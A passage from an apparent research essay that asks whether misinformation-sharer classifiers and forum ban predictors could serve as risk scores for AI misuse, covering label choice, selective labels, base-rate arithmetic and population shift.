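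The labels are a bigger problem. No person checked most of these tweets, and the language models marked about three in ten tweets on politics and climate as misinformation, which seems like a lot. Chandra and colleagues list the leading topics in the COVID-19 misinformation group. Some are conspiracy theories about the origin of the virus, but others are social distancing, patients who couldn't get tested and Donald Trump's handling of the outbreak. They acknowledge that the political topics may not be misinformation. The models may partly be picking out people who argue about politics, and if all the models make this mistake, some of the persistence is just those people continuing to argue. The matching can't correct for this because it was based on how much people tweeted, not what they tweeted about.

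### Forum bans, and a test on other sites

Unlike these newer studies, *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2015) predicts a decision by a company's own staff, which is the label an AI company would be most likely to have. The study used 18 months of reader comments from CNN, the political site Breitbart and the gaming site IGN. It tried to predict from a user's first ten posts whether moderators would eventually ban that user permanently. It compared the banned users with an equal number of users who had posted about as often and were never banned.

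They gave the classifier four kinds of information about those ten posts:

- the writing, such as its length, readability and swearing
- the user's activity, such as posts per day and how many posts went into a single thread
- other users' reactions, such as votes, replies and reports
- how many of the posts moderators had deleted, and whether deletions were becoming more frequent

With everything combined, the average AUC was 0.82. With five posts it was already 0.80.

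Then they tested each site's classifier on the other two sites.

| | Trained on CNN | Trained on IGN | Trained on Breitbart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on CNN | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Tested on IGN | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Tested on Breitbart | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

On a new site, the classifier's average AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, so it kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. A plain count of word pairs fell from 0.69 to 0.58, keeping less than half of its advantage. This larger loss would be expected if much of what the word counts had learned was specific to one site, such as the names of politicians on one and of games on another.

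This is encouraging for anyone who wants a score that works in more than one place, but the three sites used the same commenting software and the same kinds of sanction in the same years. Moving from reader comments to prompts to an AI system would be a much bigger change.

The classifier also relied heavily on moderators' earlier decisions. The share of a user's posts that moderators had deleted gave an AUC of 0.73 by itself. Moderators also decide on bans, so the classifier was partly predicting that moderators who already disliked a user's posts would continue to dislike them. Cheng and colleagues (2015) found some evidence of this. Among users who were later banned, moderators were more likely to delete a late post than an early one of similar quality. Without the deletion records the AUC was still 0.79, but some of the remaining features, such as votes and reports, came from other users'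 reactions.

The users the classifier missed are the ones a company would most want to know about. The banned users fell into two groups of about equal size. In one group, moderators had deleted more than half of users' posts, usually from the start, and the classifier caught 99% of these users. People in the other group looked much like everyone else until halfway through their time on the site, when moderators began deleting more of their posts. The classifier caught 41% of this group, and changing the training to emphasize them raised this to 57%. Posts written long before a ban were also less informative than posts written shortly before it, which suggests that some of these people changed and that their early posts contained few warning signs.

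Acting on an early score might even make users behave worse. The researchers compared pairs of users whose first five posts were similar in quality, but moderators had deleted at least four of one user's posts and at most one of the other's. The users with more deletions went on to write worse posts. The researchers used a rather weak automatic measure of quality, so the moderators may have noticed real differences that it missed. But it is quite plausible that people behave worse after treatment they see as unfair, and a company that restricted accounts because of a prediction could help make it come true.

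### Moods and bad threads

Two years later, three of the same researchers and a colleague asked how much of this behaviour comes from the person. For *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017), they paid 667 people to take a quiz and then comment on a news article about the US presidential primaries. Half got a hard quiz, answered about 2 of the 15 questions correctly on average, and learned that they had done worse than most. Separately, half saw three hostile comments already posted under the article, while the others saw mild ones. Two raters who didn't know which group a comment came from decided whether it was trolling.

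| | Easy quiz | Hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Mild comments first | 35% | 49% |
| Hostile comments first | 47% | 68% |

The figures are the share of comments that counted as trolling. A frustrating quiz and a few nasty comments almost doubled that share. The experimenters assigned people to the groups without regard to their history, so differences in character are unlikely to explain the increase.

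But the definition of trolling was broad. It included sarcasm and going off topic, and one of the examples is a comment that Ted Cruz had a good chance of becoming president. The experiment shows that many ordinary people will be rude or unhelpful in the wrong circumstances, but it is weak evidence that a hard quiz could lead them to commit fraud.

The researchers then looked at 16.5 million comments on CNN's site. Users with no earlier flagged comments wrote 26% of the comments that other readers flagged as abusive. Next, the researchers used different kinds of information to try to predict whether a comment would be flagged.

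| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| The posts just before it in the discussion | 0.74 |
| The user's whole record of flagged posts | 0.66 |
| The user's recent record | 0.60 |
| The article's topic | 0.58 |
| Time of day and day of the week | 0.53 |
| Everything | 0.78 |

The state of the conversation was a better guide than the user's record. For people with no previous flags or deletions, the AUC was below 0.56 unless the classifier could see the discussion. That is close to guessing, and these are the people for whom a company would need a prediction of a first offence. (The researchers didn't try the wording of people's earlier posts, which might have helped.)

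The 2015 and 2017 results don't necessarily conflict, because the first study predicted permanent bans and the second predicted whether a user's next comment would be abusive. A permanent ban usually follows a long run of bad posts. On CNN, the average banned user had written 264 posts, 124 of which were deleted. Building up a record like that depends a good deal on the person, while writing a single abusive comment depends more on what they have just read. The 2017 study also left banned users out of its analysis of the CNN data. This removed many of the people with the most informative records, so the analysis probably understates how useful a user's history is.

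A single offence has some predictive value. Cheng and colleagues (2017) compared pairs of users from the same discussion who had clean records until one of them wrote a post that readers flagged. That person's next post in another discussion was flagged 4.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the other user. The researchers attributed the difference to a lingering bad mood, which fits their finding that the risk was highest within five minutes and fell after that. But the first flag may also reflect an existing difference between the two people, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. In either case, more than 95% of the people with a single flagged post were not flagged the next time.

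An AI company usually sees more of the circumstances than a forum does, because it has the whole conversation. If the forum result carries over, the company would learn more from the current conversation than from last month's, which favours detecting misuse over predicting it. The result may not carry over to planned misuse, because someone running a romance scam isn't reacting to an unpleasant thread and will do much the same thing tomorrow.

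### Repeated acts compared with writing style

None of these studies ran the same later-period test on both a record of past acts and a measure of writing style. The forum study comes closest. On CNN, writing features alone had an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the record of deleted posts. Word counts lost most of their predictive value on other sites, but the researchers didn't report how well the deletion record predicted there without the other features.

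The Twitter studies point to the same conclusion. A ranking based on two months of widely shared low-credibility posts scored 34.6% out of a possible 38.1% over the following eight months. But that score is a share of total retweets, so a ranking can do very well by getting a few enormous accounts right, even if it sorts the thousands of small ones badly. The AUC weights every offender equally. The Twitter result is therefore not evidence that past acts would beat the AUC of 0.85 that Schoenmueller and colleagues got from writing and background facts together.

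Some measures of writing style are probably less fragile than others. Particular words go out of date or belong to one community. Broad measures, such as how often someone uses words about anger or power, depend less on the topic of the day. They held up reasonably well after two years, though that test included only 35 sharers. But they seem to reflect an interest in contentious subjects, which fact-checkers share.

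Repeated acts are easier to interpret than writing style. If an account has linked to fake-news sites every day for a month, there is little doubt about what its score is based on, and the user can check the record and dispute it. The carry-over to COVID-19 suggests that such a record has some predictive value outside its original subject, though less than within it. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be a record of repeated attempts to get the same kind of forbidden help. There is more support for using that record than for using a person's writing style.

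Such a record is empty for a first offender, whereas a classifier can still use that person's writing style, despite its faults. The record also takes time to build up. The Twitter accounts had long records because Twitter let them keep posting, sometimes for years. An AI company that bans people after one serious violation will rarely see a second one from the same account, and a person who comes back under a new name starts with no record.

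## How the choice of label decides what is predicted

Researchers have to decide who counts as an offender before they can train a classifier to identify offenders. Mu and Aletras counted reposts of listed sources, PAN's organisers looked for stories that fact-checkers had rated false, and Cheng and colleagues used moderators' bans. Because a classifier is trained to reproduce the labels it is given, two scores both called "misinformation spreader" can pick out quite different people.

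### Four labels for a misinformation sharer

The easiest label to apply is a link to a listed source, because a program can check every link from every account. Schoenmueller and colleagues note that this catches people who share misinformation, whether deliberately or unknowingly, but misses misinformation from unlisted publishers. It also leaves most posts unlabeled. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) matched links in a large collection of X posts against a list of unreliable sites and a list of mainstream outlets, and labeled only about 2.2% of the records, 0.82% as low-credibility and 1.38% as high-credibility. Researchers also don't agree on the lists, and Bozarth, Saraf and Budak compared five different lists of fake-news sites in *Higher Ground?* (2020).

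A second label is sharing an article that fact-checkers have rated false. This is more precise because it concerns a particular claim, but fact-checkers can review only a few claims. One of Meta's main fact-checking partners reviewed about 125 stories a month at its peak, according to MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation*. *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders* (2024) identified 5,613 spreaders of health misinformation on Twitter, using a list of at most 58 web pages and tweets. Someone who had shared a hundred other false health stories but none of these would not have counted. *A Hierarchical Network-Oriented Analysis of User Participation in Misinformation Spread on WhatsApp* (2021) allows for this problem, which is unusual, by calling the remaining messages "unchecked" rather than true. PAN's comparison group was people with no known false stories.

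The third label is suspension by the platform. A platform may suspend people for spam, harassment or running fake accounts as well as for misinformation, and outsiders can usually see that an account is gone but not why.

The fourth label comes from Community Notes, a system on X in which users propose corrections to posts and other users rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 8.9% of human-written notes appeared publicly between September 2025 and March 2026, and that most notes never got enough ratings. A post without a public note may therefore be accurate, or its proposed note may have received too few ratings.

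The choice between Community Notes and professional fact-checks affects which posts are labeled more than which verdict they get. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) found that few posts had both a Community Note and a reply from another user citing a professional fact-check, but when they did, the verdicts matched 80.2% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from note writers relying on professional fact-checks, a practice that *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) examines. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) found that volunteers tend to check posts from influential accounts, while experts more often check posts that less influential users share.

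### One account under all four labels

Imagine a user called Ruth. Over a year she reposts three stories from a site on the list of unreliable sources. The stories, about a court verdict, a storm warning and a football result, are all accurate. She shares a newspaper article that gets a vaccine statistic badly wrong, but no fact-checker ever looks at it. She posts a screenshot of a politician's message that she knows is doctored. Several people propose notes correcting it, but the politician's opponents rate them unhelpful and none appears. Finally, she advertises her candle business in 200 identical replies, and the platform suspends her for spam.

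| Label | What counts | Ruth's result |
|---|---|---|
| Three reposts from listed sources | Three accurate stories | Offender |
| Shared a fact-checked false article | Nothing | Harmless |
| Suspended by the platform | Candle adverts | Offender |
| Post with a public Community Note | Nothing | Harmless |

Two of the labels make Ruth an offender, but neither does so because she spread a falsehood. The two false things she did share don't count under any of the labels. The other two results would also have changed if a fact-checker had had time to check the vaccine article, or if a few more of the politician's opponents had accepted a note. A classifier trained on the first label would learn that people who write like Ruth are unreliable, while one trained on the second would learn from the same tweets that they are reliable.

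Changing the label can also change how accurate a score appears, as it did for Siddique and colleagues' detector.

### Suspensions and politics

Suspension, the third label, is the most like an AI company's bans and has caused the most political argument. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 Twitter users who had posted in October 2020 about the US presidential election. Half had used the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second, according to the Oxford press release by Mosleh (2024), *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*.

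The Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites before the election. Because fact-checkers may lean left and so distrust conservative sites, the researchers also used trust ratings from a politically balanced panel of 970 ordinary Republicans and Democrats. By those ratings, the median Trump-hashtag user still shared four times as many low-quality links as the median Biden-hashtag user, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* The Trump group also shared more low-quality links when only the Republicans' ratings counted. The panel doesn't seem to have been hostile to right-leaning news in general, since it rated the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* fairly highly.

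A rule that ignores politics can still suspend more users on one side. Suppose a platform suspends a random half of the users who share more than ten low-quality links. If 200 out of 1,000 conservatives and 50 out of 1,000 liberals pass that limit, it will suspend, on average, 100 conservatives and 25 liberals. That is four times as many conservatives, even though a conservative and a liberal who behave the same way run the same risk.

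But a biased platform can produce the same ratio, so the ratio alone isn't enough to tell the two platforms apart. Suppose 160 conservatives and 60 liberals pass the limit, and moderators suspend 60% of the conservatives but only 40% of the liberals. They would suspend 96 conservatives and 24 liberals, which is again four to one.

Mosleh and colleagues therefore conclude only that the gap in suspensions is not, by itself, evidence that Twitter was biased, but their study does not rule bias out. Settling the question would require knowing why Twitter suspended each account and comparing people who had done the same things. The Trump group also had a higher estimated likelihood of being bots, which might explain some of the suspensions. Even if Twitter enforced its rules evenly, people could reasonably disagree about whether they were the right rules, including how much weight to give low-quality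 links compared with, say, harassment.

A score trained on these suspensions could use the Trump hashtag as a shortcut, whether or not Twitter suspended people fairly. Flagging everyone in the sample who used the hashtag would have caught about 81% of the people Twitter later suspended, but four in five of those flagged kept their accounts. Removing the hashtag from the input wouldn't be enough to remove the shortcut, because Mu and Aletras's word lists show how much political interest comes through in the rest of what people write.

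### When users decide what is misleading

Community Notes should be less open to complaints about biased fact-checkers, because ordinary users write and rate the notes. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024. They estimated each poster's party from the accounts the person followed, and used a language model to analyze the person's tweets when two methods disagreed or one was unavailable.

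About 60% of the proposed notes were on posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 notes that raters of differing views found helpful, the share was 70%. It was highest for posts about health, at 82%, and lowest for posts about the economy, at 64%.

Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394, so the imbalance does not appear to come from Republicans posting more. Renault and colleagues also argue that it does not come from Democrats proposing more notes. If it did, the imbalance should have been smaller among the helpful notes, which need agreement across the political divide, but it was larger.

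That is a good argument, but it has at least one gap. A note on a Republican's or Democrat's post usually needs some approval from raters who tend to side with the poster's party. If Republican-leaning raters were more willing than Democratic-leaning raters to admit their own side's errors, more notes would appear on Republicans' posts even if both parties posted equally many falsehoods. The published comparison doesn't test for this. Still, the difference would disappear completely only if fact-checkers, balanced panels and Community Notes raters were all wrong in the same direction.

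The agreement rule also makes it harder to label falsehoods that divide people politically. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found that the features that make the system credible also make it less effective on polarising topics. In Renault and colleagues' data, users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, but only 13 became public. The other notes may have been bad, or the raters may have split along party lines.

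### Objections to the word "misinformation"

Some critics object to the category of misinformation itself. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) cites a review that found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms in health research alone. The Cato Institute's *Misleading panic over misinformation* complains that people often use the word for claims that are not objectively false but that someone considers misleading. Martin (2026), in *What’s wrong with misinformation?*, examined several studies of Covid misinformation and found that the researchers assumed they had the truth and ignored the question of who decides what counts as misinformation. Williams (2022) argues in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding* that the whole subject distracts from more important ways in which information misleads people.

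The critics have a point, and it matters more for scoring people than for studying a whole platform, because a doubtful label that adds some error to an average can also lead to a particular person losing their account. In Chandra and colleagues' study, for instance, some ordinary criticism of Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic seems to have been labeled as misinformation.

Even so, Mosleh and colleagues' Republican raters distrusted many of the same sites as everyone else, which is hard to explain if "low-quality" only means "conservative". *Misinformed about misinformation*, a reply to critics of the field, recommends that researchers specify what kind of misinformation they studied and how far their findings might apply to other kinds. For an account score, that would mean replacing "likely to spread disinformation" with something like "likely to repost three stories from these 159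 sites". A reviewer who sees the longer description is less likely to treat the user as a liar.

### Did they know it was false?

None of the four labels records whether the person believed what they shared, a distinction the law often makes. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) counted 185 legal instruments worldwide aimed at people who knowingly share false information, compared with 69 that apply to people who share it unintentionally or carelessly.

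Researchers often cite a figure of 16% for knowingly sharing false headlines, but its meaning has changed since it appeared in Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues' *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021). *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) gives it as the share of headlines "identified as false" that people purposefully shared anyway, which is not what the original paper measured. The figure could also easily be misread as the share of people who lie.

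In the experiment, 710 Americans saw a mix of true and false headlines. One group said which they would share, while the other judged each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it. Suppose the first group would share 30 out of every 100 false headlines and the second group only 15. The researchers would attribute the difference of 15 to inattention, because people no longer wanted to share those headlines once they had thought about accuracy. If the second group believed 10 of the remaining 15, the researchers would attribute those to confusion. The last 5, about 17% of the original 30, are headlines that people would share while thinking them false.

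Inattention accounted for 51.2% of the false headlines that people were willing to share, confusion for 33.1%, and knowing sharing for 15.8% (95% interval 11.1% to 21.5%). The last figure is not a percentage of people, or of the headlines they recognised as false. It may also be too low, because someone who has just told a researcher that a headline is false might be embarrassed to add that they would share it.

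Sharing a headline can be a weak sign of believing it. In another of Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, 15.7% of Republicans thought a false headline about migrants arrested with suicide vests was accurate, but 51.1% would consider sharing it.

*Who knowingly shares false political information online?* reports a 2022 survey of 2,001 Americans, 14% of whom agreed that they share political information on social media "even though I believe it may be false". Believing that something may be false is weaker than knowing that it is, and people may hide such behaviour or admit to it as a joke. Unlike the studies based on links, suspensions and notes, the survey found no significant association between this kind of sharing and political identity. This may be partly because the survey relied on self-reports, but people who share unreliable stories and people who share stories they doubt may also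 be largely different groups.

AI misuse, by contrast, usually depends on intent. If most sharing of false news comes from inattention or honest mistakes, a score trained on it will mostly flag people who are careless or too trusting, and there is little reason to expect many of them to be fraudsters. The heaviest sharers might be different, but the experiment doesn't separate them from the rest.

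### Four labels for AI misuse

An AI company that trained a score on its own users would have to choose a label too. The most plentiful is a refused request, which the company can record automatically. But refusals depend on the model as well as the user. If a new version of the model is less cautious, fewer users are labelled as offenders even though nobody has changed their behaviour. The model may also refuse novelists, nurses and curious teenagers, but never refuse a competent fraudster who asks for a polite customer-service email.

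A policy flag comes from a separate system that checks conversations against the company's rules. It can reflect more context than a single refusal and can catch harmful requests that the model answered. However, different systems can give different results for the same conversation, so the label depends partly on which one the company used.

Bans are rarer and usually more carefully decided, particularly when a person has read the conversation. But companies have different thresholds for banning people and ban them for different reasons, which their records may not separate. A ban also doesn't show whether anyone would have come to harm.

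Confirmed harm is the label closest to what the company wants to prevent. An account would get this label if, for example, a victim lost money to a scam and investigators traced the messages to the account. Such cases are likely to be few and to be confirmed months late, and they over-represent crimes that leave good evidence. They might be very useful for checking a risk score, but there may be too few to train one.

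The same AI user can also be labeled differently depending on whether the label records refusals, flags, bans or harm. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, might have a dozen refusals and several flags but no ban, and have harmed nobody. A romance scammer who only asks for affectionate letters might have several victims but no refusals, flags or ban.

### Learning only from the accounts someone checked

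A company that uses bans as its label also faces a problem statisticians call selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be seen. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime. Developers can therefore train a risk score only on people whom judges released. Similarly, doctors may give the definitive test for a disease only to patients they already suspect of having it, which can distort estimates of how well a cheaper test works. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of this "verification bias" to 1983.

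When an AI company bans someone, it doesn't learn what that person would have done next. It also usually doesn't learn how people used the accounts it never reviews, and those accounts go into the training data as harmless.

Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts, of which 50 belong to people writing malware and 50 to romance scammers. Its filters mainly detect dangerous code. Staff review 500 accounts and ban 40 malware writers and 2 scammers, which leaves 58 misusers labeled as harmless. The company then trains a classifier on the bans, and the classifier flags all 50 malware writers and no one else.

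Measured against the bans, this score caught 40 of the 42 known offenders, a sensitivity of 95%. It also raised 10 apparent false alarms, which puts its precision at 80%. But those 10 are malware writers whom the staff missed, so its true precision is 100%. Its true sensitivity is only 50%, because it missed every scammer. Testing on held-back accounts wouldn't reveal either error, since the labels for those accounts come from the same reviews.

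If staff now review the accounts with the highest scores, they will find more malware and even fewer scams, making next year's training data even more lopsided. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) works through a simple mathematical case of this feedback. A model accepts only one kind of applicant, and outcomes are recorded only for those accepted, all of them good. When someone retrains the model on those outcomes, the best fit is the most extreme setting available, because the data contain no counterexamples. For the AI company, the equivalent would be a score tied more closely to malware, and less to other misuse, with each retraining.

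Labels can reflect reviewers' habits even when everyone's posts are open to inspection, as the moderators' deletions in Cheng and colleagues' forum study suggest. Labels based on links largely avoid this problem, because a program can check every account's links against the same list, whether or not a moderator has reviewed the account. An AI company has no obvious equivalent for labeling a user's purpose.

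Statistical corrections can help if the company has recorded everything that influenced its reviewers, but often it won't have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers the harder case in which the decision-maker, such as a judge, has information that the algorithm lacks. At an AI company, a reviewer might have seen a tip from a bank that nobody added to the account's history. Without further assumptions, the data may then support only a range of possible answers. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for the risk of severe losses, and how much they would narrow if someone uncovered more of the missing outcomes.

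The most direct way to uncover them is to review some accounts at random, whatever their scores. In the invented company, a random sample of 1,000 accounts would contain about five malware writers and five scammers, enough to show that the bans were missing some misuse. But staff would have to read the private conversations of about 990 people who had done nothing wrong, and they might still mistake a good scammer's letters for real ones.

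## What happens to a score when misuse is rare and the population changes

When misuse is rare, most of the accounts a company flags may be harmless, even if it has fixed every problem with its labels. A small error rate across a huge number of harmless accounts can produce more wrong flags than there are offenders. Most of the classification studies avoided this problem by collecting about as many offenders as non-offenders.

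### From sensitivity to precision

Take N accounts with a base rate of b. A score with sensitivity s flags s × b × N offenders. If its false positive rate is f, it also flags f × (1 − b) × N harmless accounts. Dividing the offenders flagged by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

It is often easier to count the right flags for each wrong one:

right flags / wrong flags = (s / f) × b / (1 − b)

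Recall averaged just under 80% across the two groups in Mu and Aletras's test, so suppose a score has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. The false positive rate is then 20%, and s / f is 4. About 45% of the users in their data were unreliable, which gives a precision of 76%. At a base rate of 1%, the same score produces 4 correct flags for every 99 false ones, a precision of 3.9%. At 0.1%, it produces 4 correct flags for every 999 false ones, a precision of 0.4%.

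| Base rate | Precision with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity | Precision with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 76% | 99% |
| 10% | 31% | 91% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.9% |

The formula also shows that reducing false positives can help much more than raising sensitivity. Raising the first score's sensitivity from 80% to 100% only raises s / f from 4 to 5, while cutting its false positive rate from 20% to 1% raises it to 80. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for invented citations. Some caught at least 87% of them, but also flagged so many genuine references that, at a realistic base rate of 2%, fewer than one in 35 of their flags would be right. The best independent tool would reach a precision of only about 16%.

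Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI companies did. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If the false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

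Axelsson found that some detectors that looked for known attacks came close to the required false alarm rate in tests. Those that treated unusual behaviour as suspicious had rates at least ten times too high. These systems are old, but the arithmetic still applies. Axelsson also worried about the people answering the alarms. There were no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of people running power stations and factories suggested that most would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

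### A hypothetical AI company

Suppose an AI company has 100 million accounts, and 1 in 10,000 will misuse its model in the next year. (Both numbers are invented.) The company's risk score has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, much better than any of the text classifiers tested on Twitter.

| | Will misuse the model | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 999,900 | 1,008,900 |
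| Not flagged | 1,000 | 98,990,100 | 98,991,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 100,000,000 |

About one in 112 flagged accounts belongs to a misuser. The score still contains a lot of information, since a flagged account is 89 times as likely as a random one to belong to a misuser. But a company that banned every flagged account would ban about a million harmless people to stop 9,000 misusers.

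For half the flags to be right, there could be only 9,000 false ones. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.009% (9,000 / 99,990,000), 111 times lower than the 1% in the example.

It would also be hard to show that a score's false-flag rate was as low as 0.009%. If a test on n harmless accounts produces no false flags, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The company would therefore need to test about 33,000 harmless accounts without a false flag. Mu and Aletras's test set contained about 700 reliable users, so even a perfect result would only have shown that the rate was below about 0.4%. And 33,000 accounts chosen at random would include about three real misusers, so someone would have to investigate each flag to learn whether it was false.

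Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for scams and bullying. An outside software company commissioned the study, and AI models wrote all the messages. On English messages about payment fraud, the service flagged 85% of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones, so its precision was 100%. But the test included only a little over 100 harmless messages, so the true false positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, precision would be about 20% if only 1% of messages were harmful.

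The rarer the target, the lower the false positive rate has to be. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) repeats an example in which a program searches 100 billion web documents for 10,000 in a rare language. It finds 9,900 of them. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, about what the AI company needs, it also flags 10 million documents in other languages, so only about one in a thousand flagged documents is in the rare language.

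### Adjusting the score to a new base rate

Many classifiers give each account a probability, such as 0.90, instead of a plain flag. If a company trained the classifier on a sample in which 45% of accounts offended, that number is only meaningful for a population in which 45% offend. A standard formula converts it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' theorem, and Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves an equivalent version. If p is the original probability, b the base rate in the training data and b′ the new base rate, the adjusted probability is:

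p′ = (b′/b)p / [(b′/b)p + ((1 − b′)/(1 − b))(1 − p)]

Suppose a classifier trained at a base rate of 45% gives an account a score of 0.90, but the true base rate is 1%. The numerator is (0.01/0.45) × 0.90 = 0.02, and the other term in the denominator is (0.99/0.55) × 0.10 = 0.18. The adjusted probability is therefore 0.02/(0.02 + 0.18), or 10%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the adjusted probability is about 1 in 910.

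This adjustment makes the score a more accurate probability, but it doesn't improve the classifier. Accounts stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) also shows that an error in the log odds (the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) stays the same size after the adjustment. If the 0.90 should have been 0.80, the classifier overstated the odds by a factor of 2.25, and the adjusted odds will be too high by the same factor.

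The company also needs to know the new base rate, and for AI misuse it may not know it. Saerens and colleagues give a method for estimating it from unlabeled accounts. The company guesses a base rate, adjusts every score to fit that guess, uses the average adjusted score as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In a test on artificial data where the true share was 10%, this method gave an average estimate of 14.7%, compared with 18.1% for an older method. An error of a few percentage points is acceptable for many purposes, but it makes the estimate useless when the true share is 0.01%.

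The older method shows why rare behaviour is so difficult to count this way. It starts from the share of accounts flagged, subtracts the false positive rate, and divides by s − f. The invented AI company flags 1.0089% of its accounts, which gives the correct answer:

(0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.0001

If the company believes its false positive rate is 0.99% when it is really 1%, its estimate of the number of misusers more than doubles. If it believes the rate is 1.01%, the estimate is below zero.

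### The condition the formula needs

The adjustment only works if offenders' scores are distributed the same way in both populations, and non-offenders' scores are too. For example, if 30% of offenders in the training data scored above 0.9, then 30% of offenders in the new population must also score above 0.9. Only the proportion of offenders may change. Statisticians call this prior probability shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that this condition allows someone to reuse the old sensitivity and false positive rate. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes it from other changes, including ones in which the same features come to mean something different.

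Saerens and colleagues note that the condition is natural when researchers choose training examples only by label. An AI company could meet it, at least at first, by training on 5,000 banned accounts and 5,000 randomly chosen harmless ones, then adjusting the result to its true base rate. But the misinformation datasets don't meet it even for Twitter, because PAN's organisers picked the heaviest sharers and Mu and Aletras left out borderline users.

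A change in population can reduce a score's accuracy as much as a change in base rate. Two AI models, Claude and Gemini, wrote most of Tuzhykov's test messages, and a third, Qwen, wrote a small English-only set. All three wrote about the same kinds of harm from the same instructions, but the service performed worse on Qwen's messages. It caught 93.6% of Claude's harmful messages and wrongly flagged 0.7% of its harmless ones, compared with 67.9% and 7.7% for Qwen. At a base rate of 1%, these rates imply a precision of 57% on messages like Claude's and 8% on messages like Qwen's. The 8% is very rough because the Qwen set had only 54 messages and two false flags.

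The population of harmless users can change too. In *HALLMARK*, language models with earlier training cutoffs tended to flag unfamiliar references, and GPT-5.1's false positive rate on such references rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. An AI company could have the same problem whenever it attracts a new kind of customer. If thousands of hospital laboratories signed up, a score trained on everyone else might flag them for ordinary questions about pathogens.

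### From posts to prompts

Carrying a score over from social media to an AI product changes nearly everything the formula needs to stay fixed.

People raise different topics with ChatGPT than on social media. Schoenmueller and colleagues linked sharing fake news to using words about anger, religion and power, which suit a place where people argue in public. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Only a small share was self-expression, which OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines as stating views or feelings without wanting any information or action in return. A classifier that looks for angry opinions would find few in requests for practical help.

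People also use words for different purposes in prompts than in tweets. In another experiment, Schoenmueller and colleagues linked people's tweets to their survey answers and found that people who used more words about power tended to feel a need for it. The same words in a prompt may come from a history essay that a student wants to shorten. Many prompts contain text that somebody else wrote, such as a contract, an email from a landlord or a block of code. A score calculated as if the user wrote all of this text will sometimes describe someone else.

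The label also changes, for example from reposting Infowars to writing malware. The formula can't correct for this, because it only adjusts the probability of a single event from one base rate to another.

Finally, people who misuse AI have more reason to hide than the people in the Twitter datasets, most of whom posted openly with no idea that anyone would score them. Axelsson warned that intruders would learn how a commercial detector worked and vary their methods to evade it. In the largest test that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply on attacks the detectors hadn't seen before. False alarm rates didn't rise, but Axelsson suspected this was because the ordinary traffic in the test had stayed the same. A scammer who knows that a company scores writing style can ask another program to rewrite the prompts.

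A score trained on prompts avoids the first three problems because its training data has the right kind of text and the right label. It can still become less accurate as people adapt to it and as the product changes every few months. The company would have to keep measuring the score's sensitivity and false positive rate on recent accounts.

### If misinformation sharers did misuse AI more often

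Suppose that the company could somehow match all its users to their social media accounts, and that the fifth with the highest misinformation scores were three times as likely as everyone else to misuse its model. That would be a fairly strong link between the old score and AI misuse.

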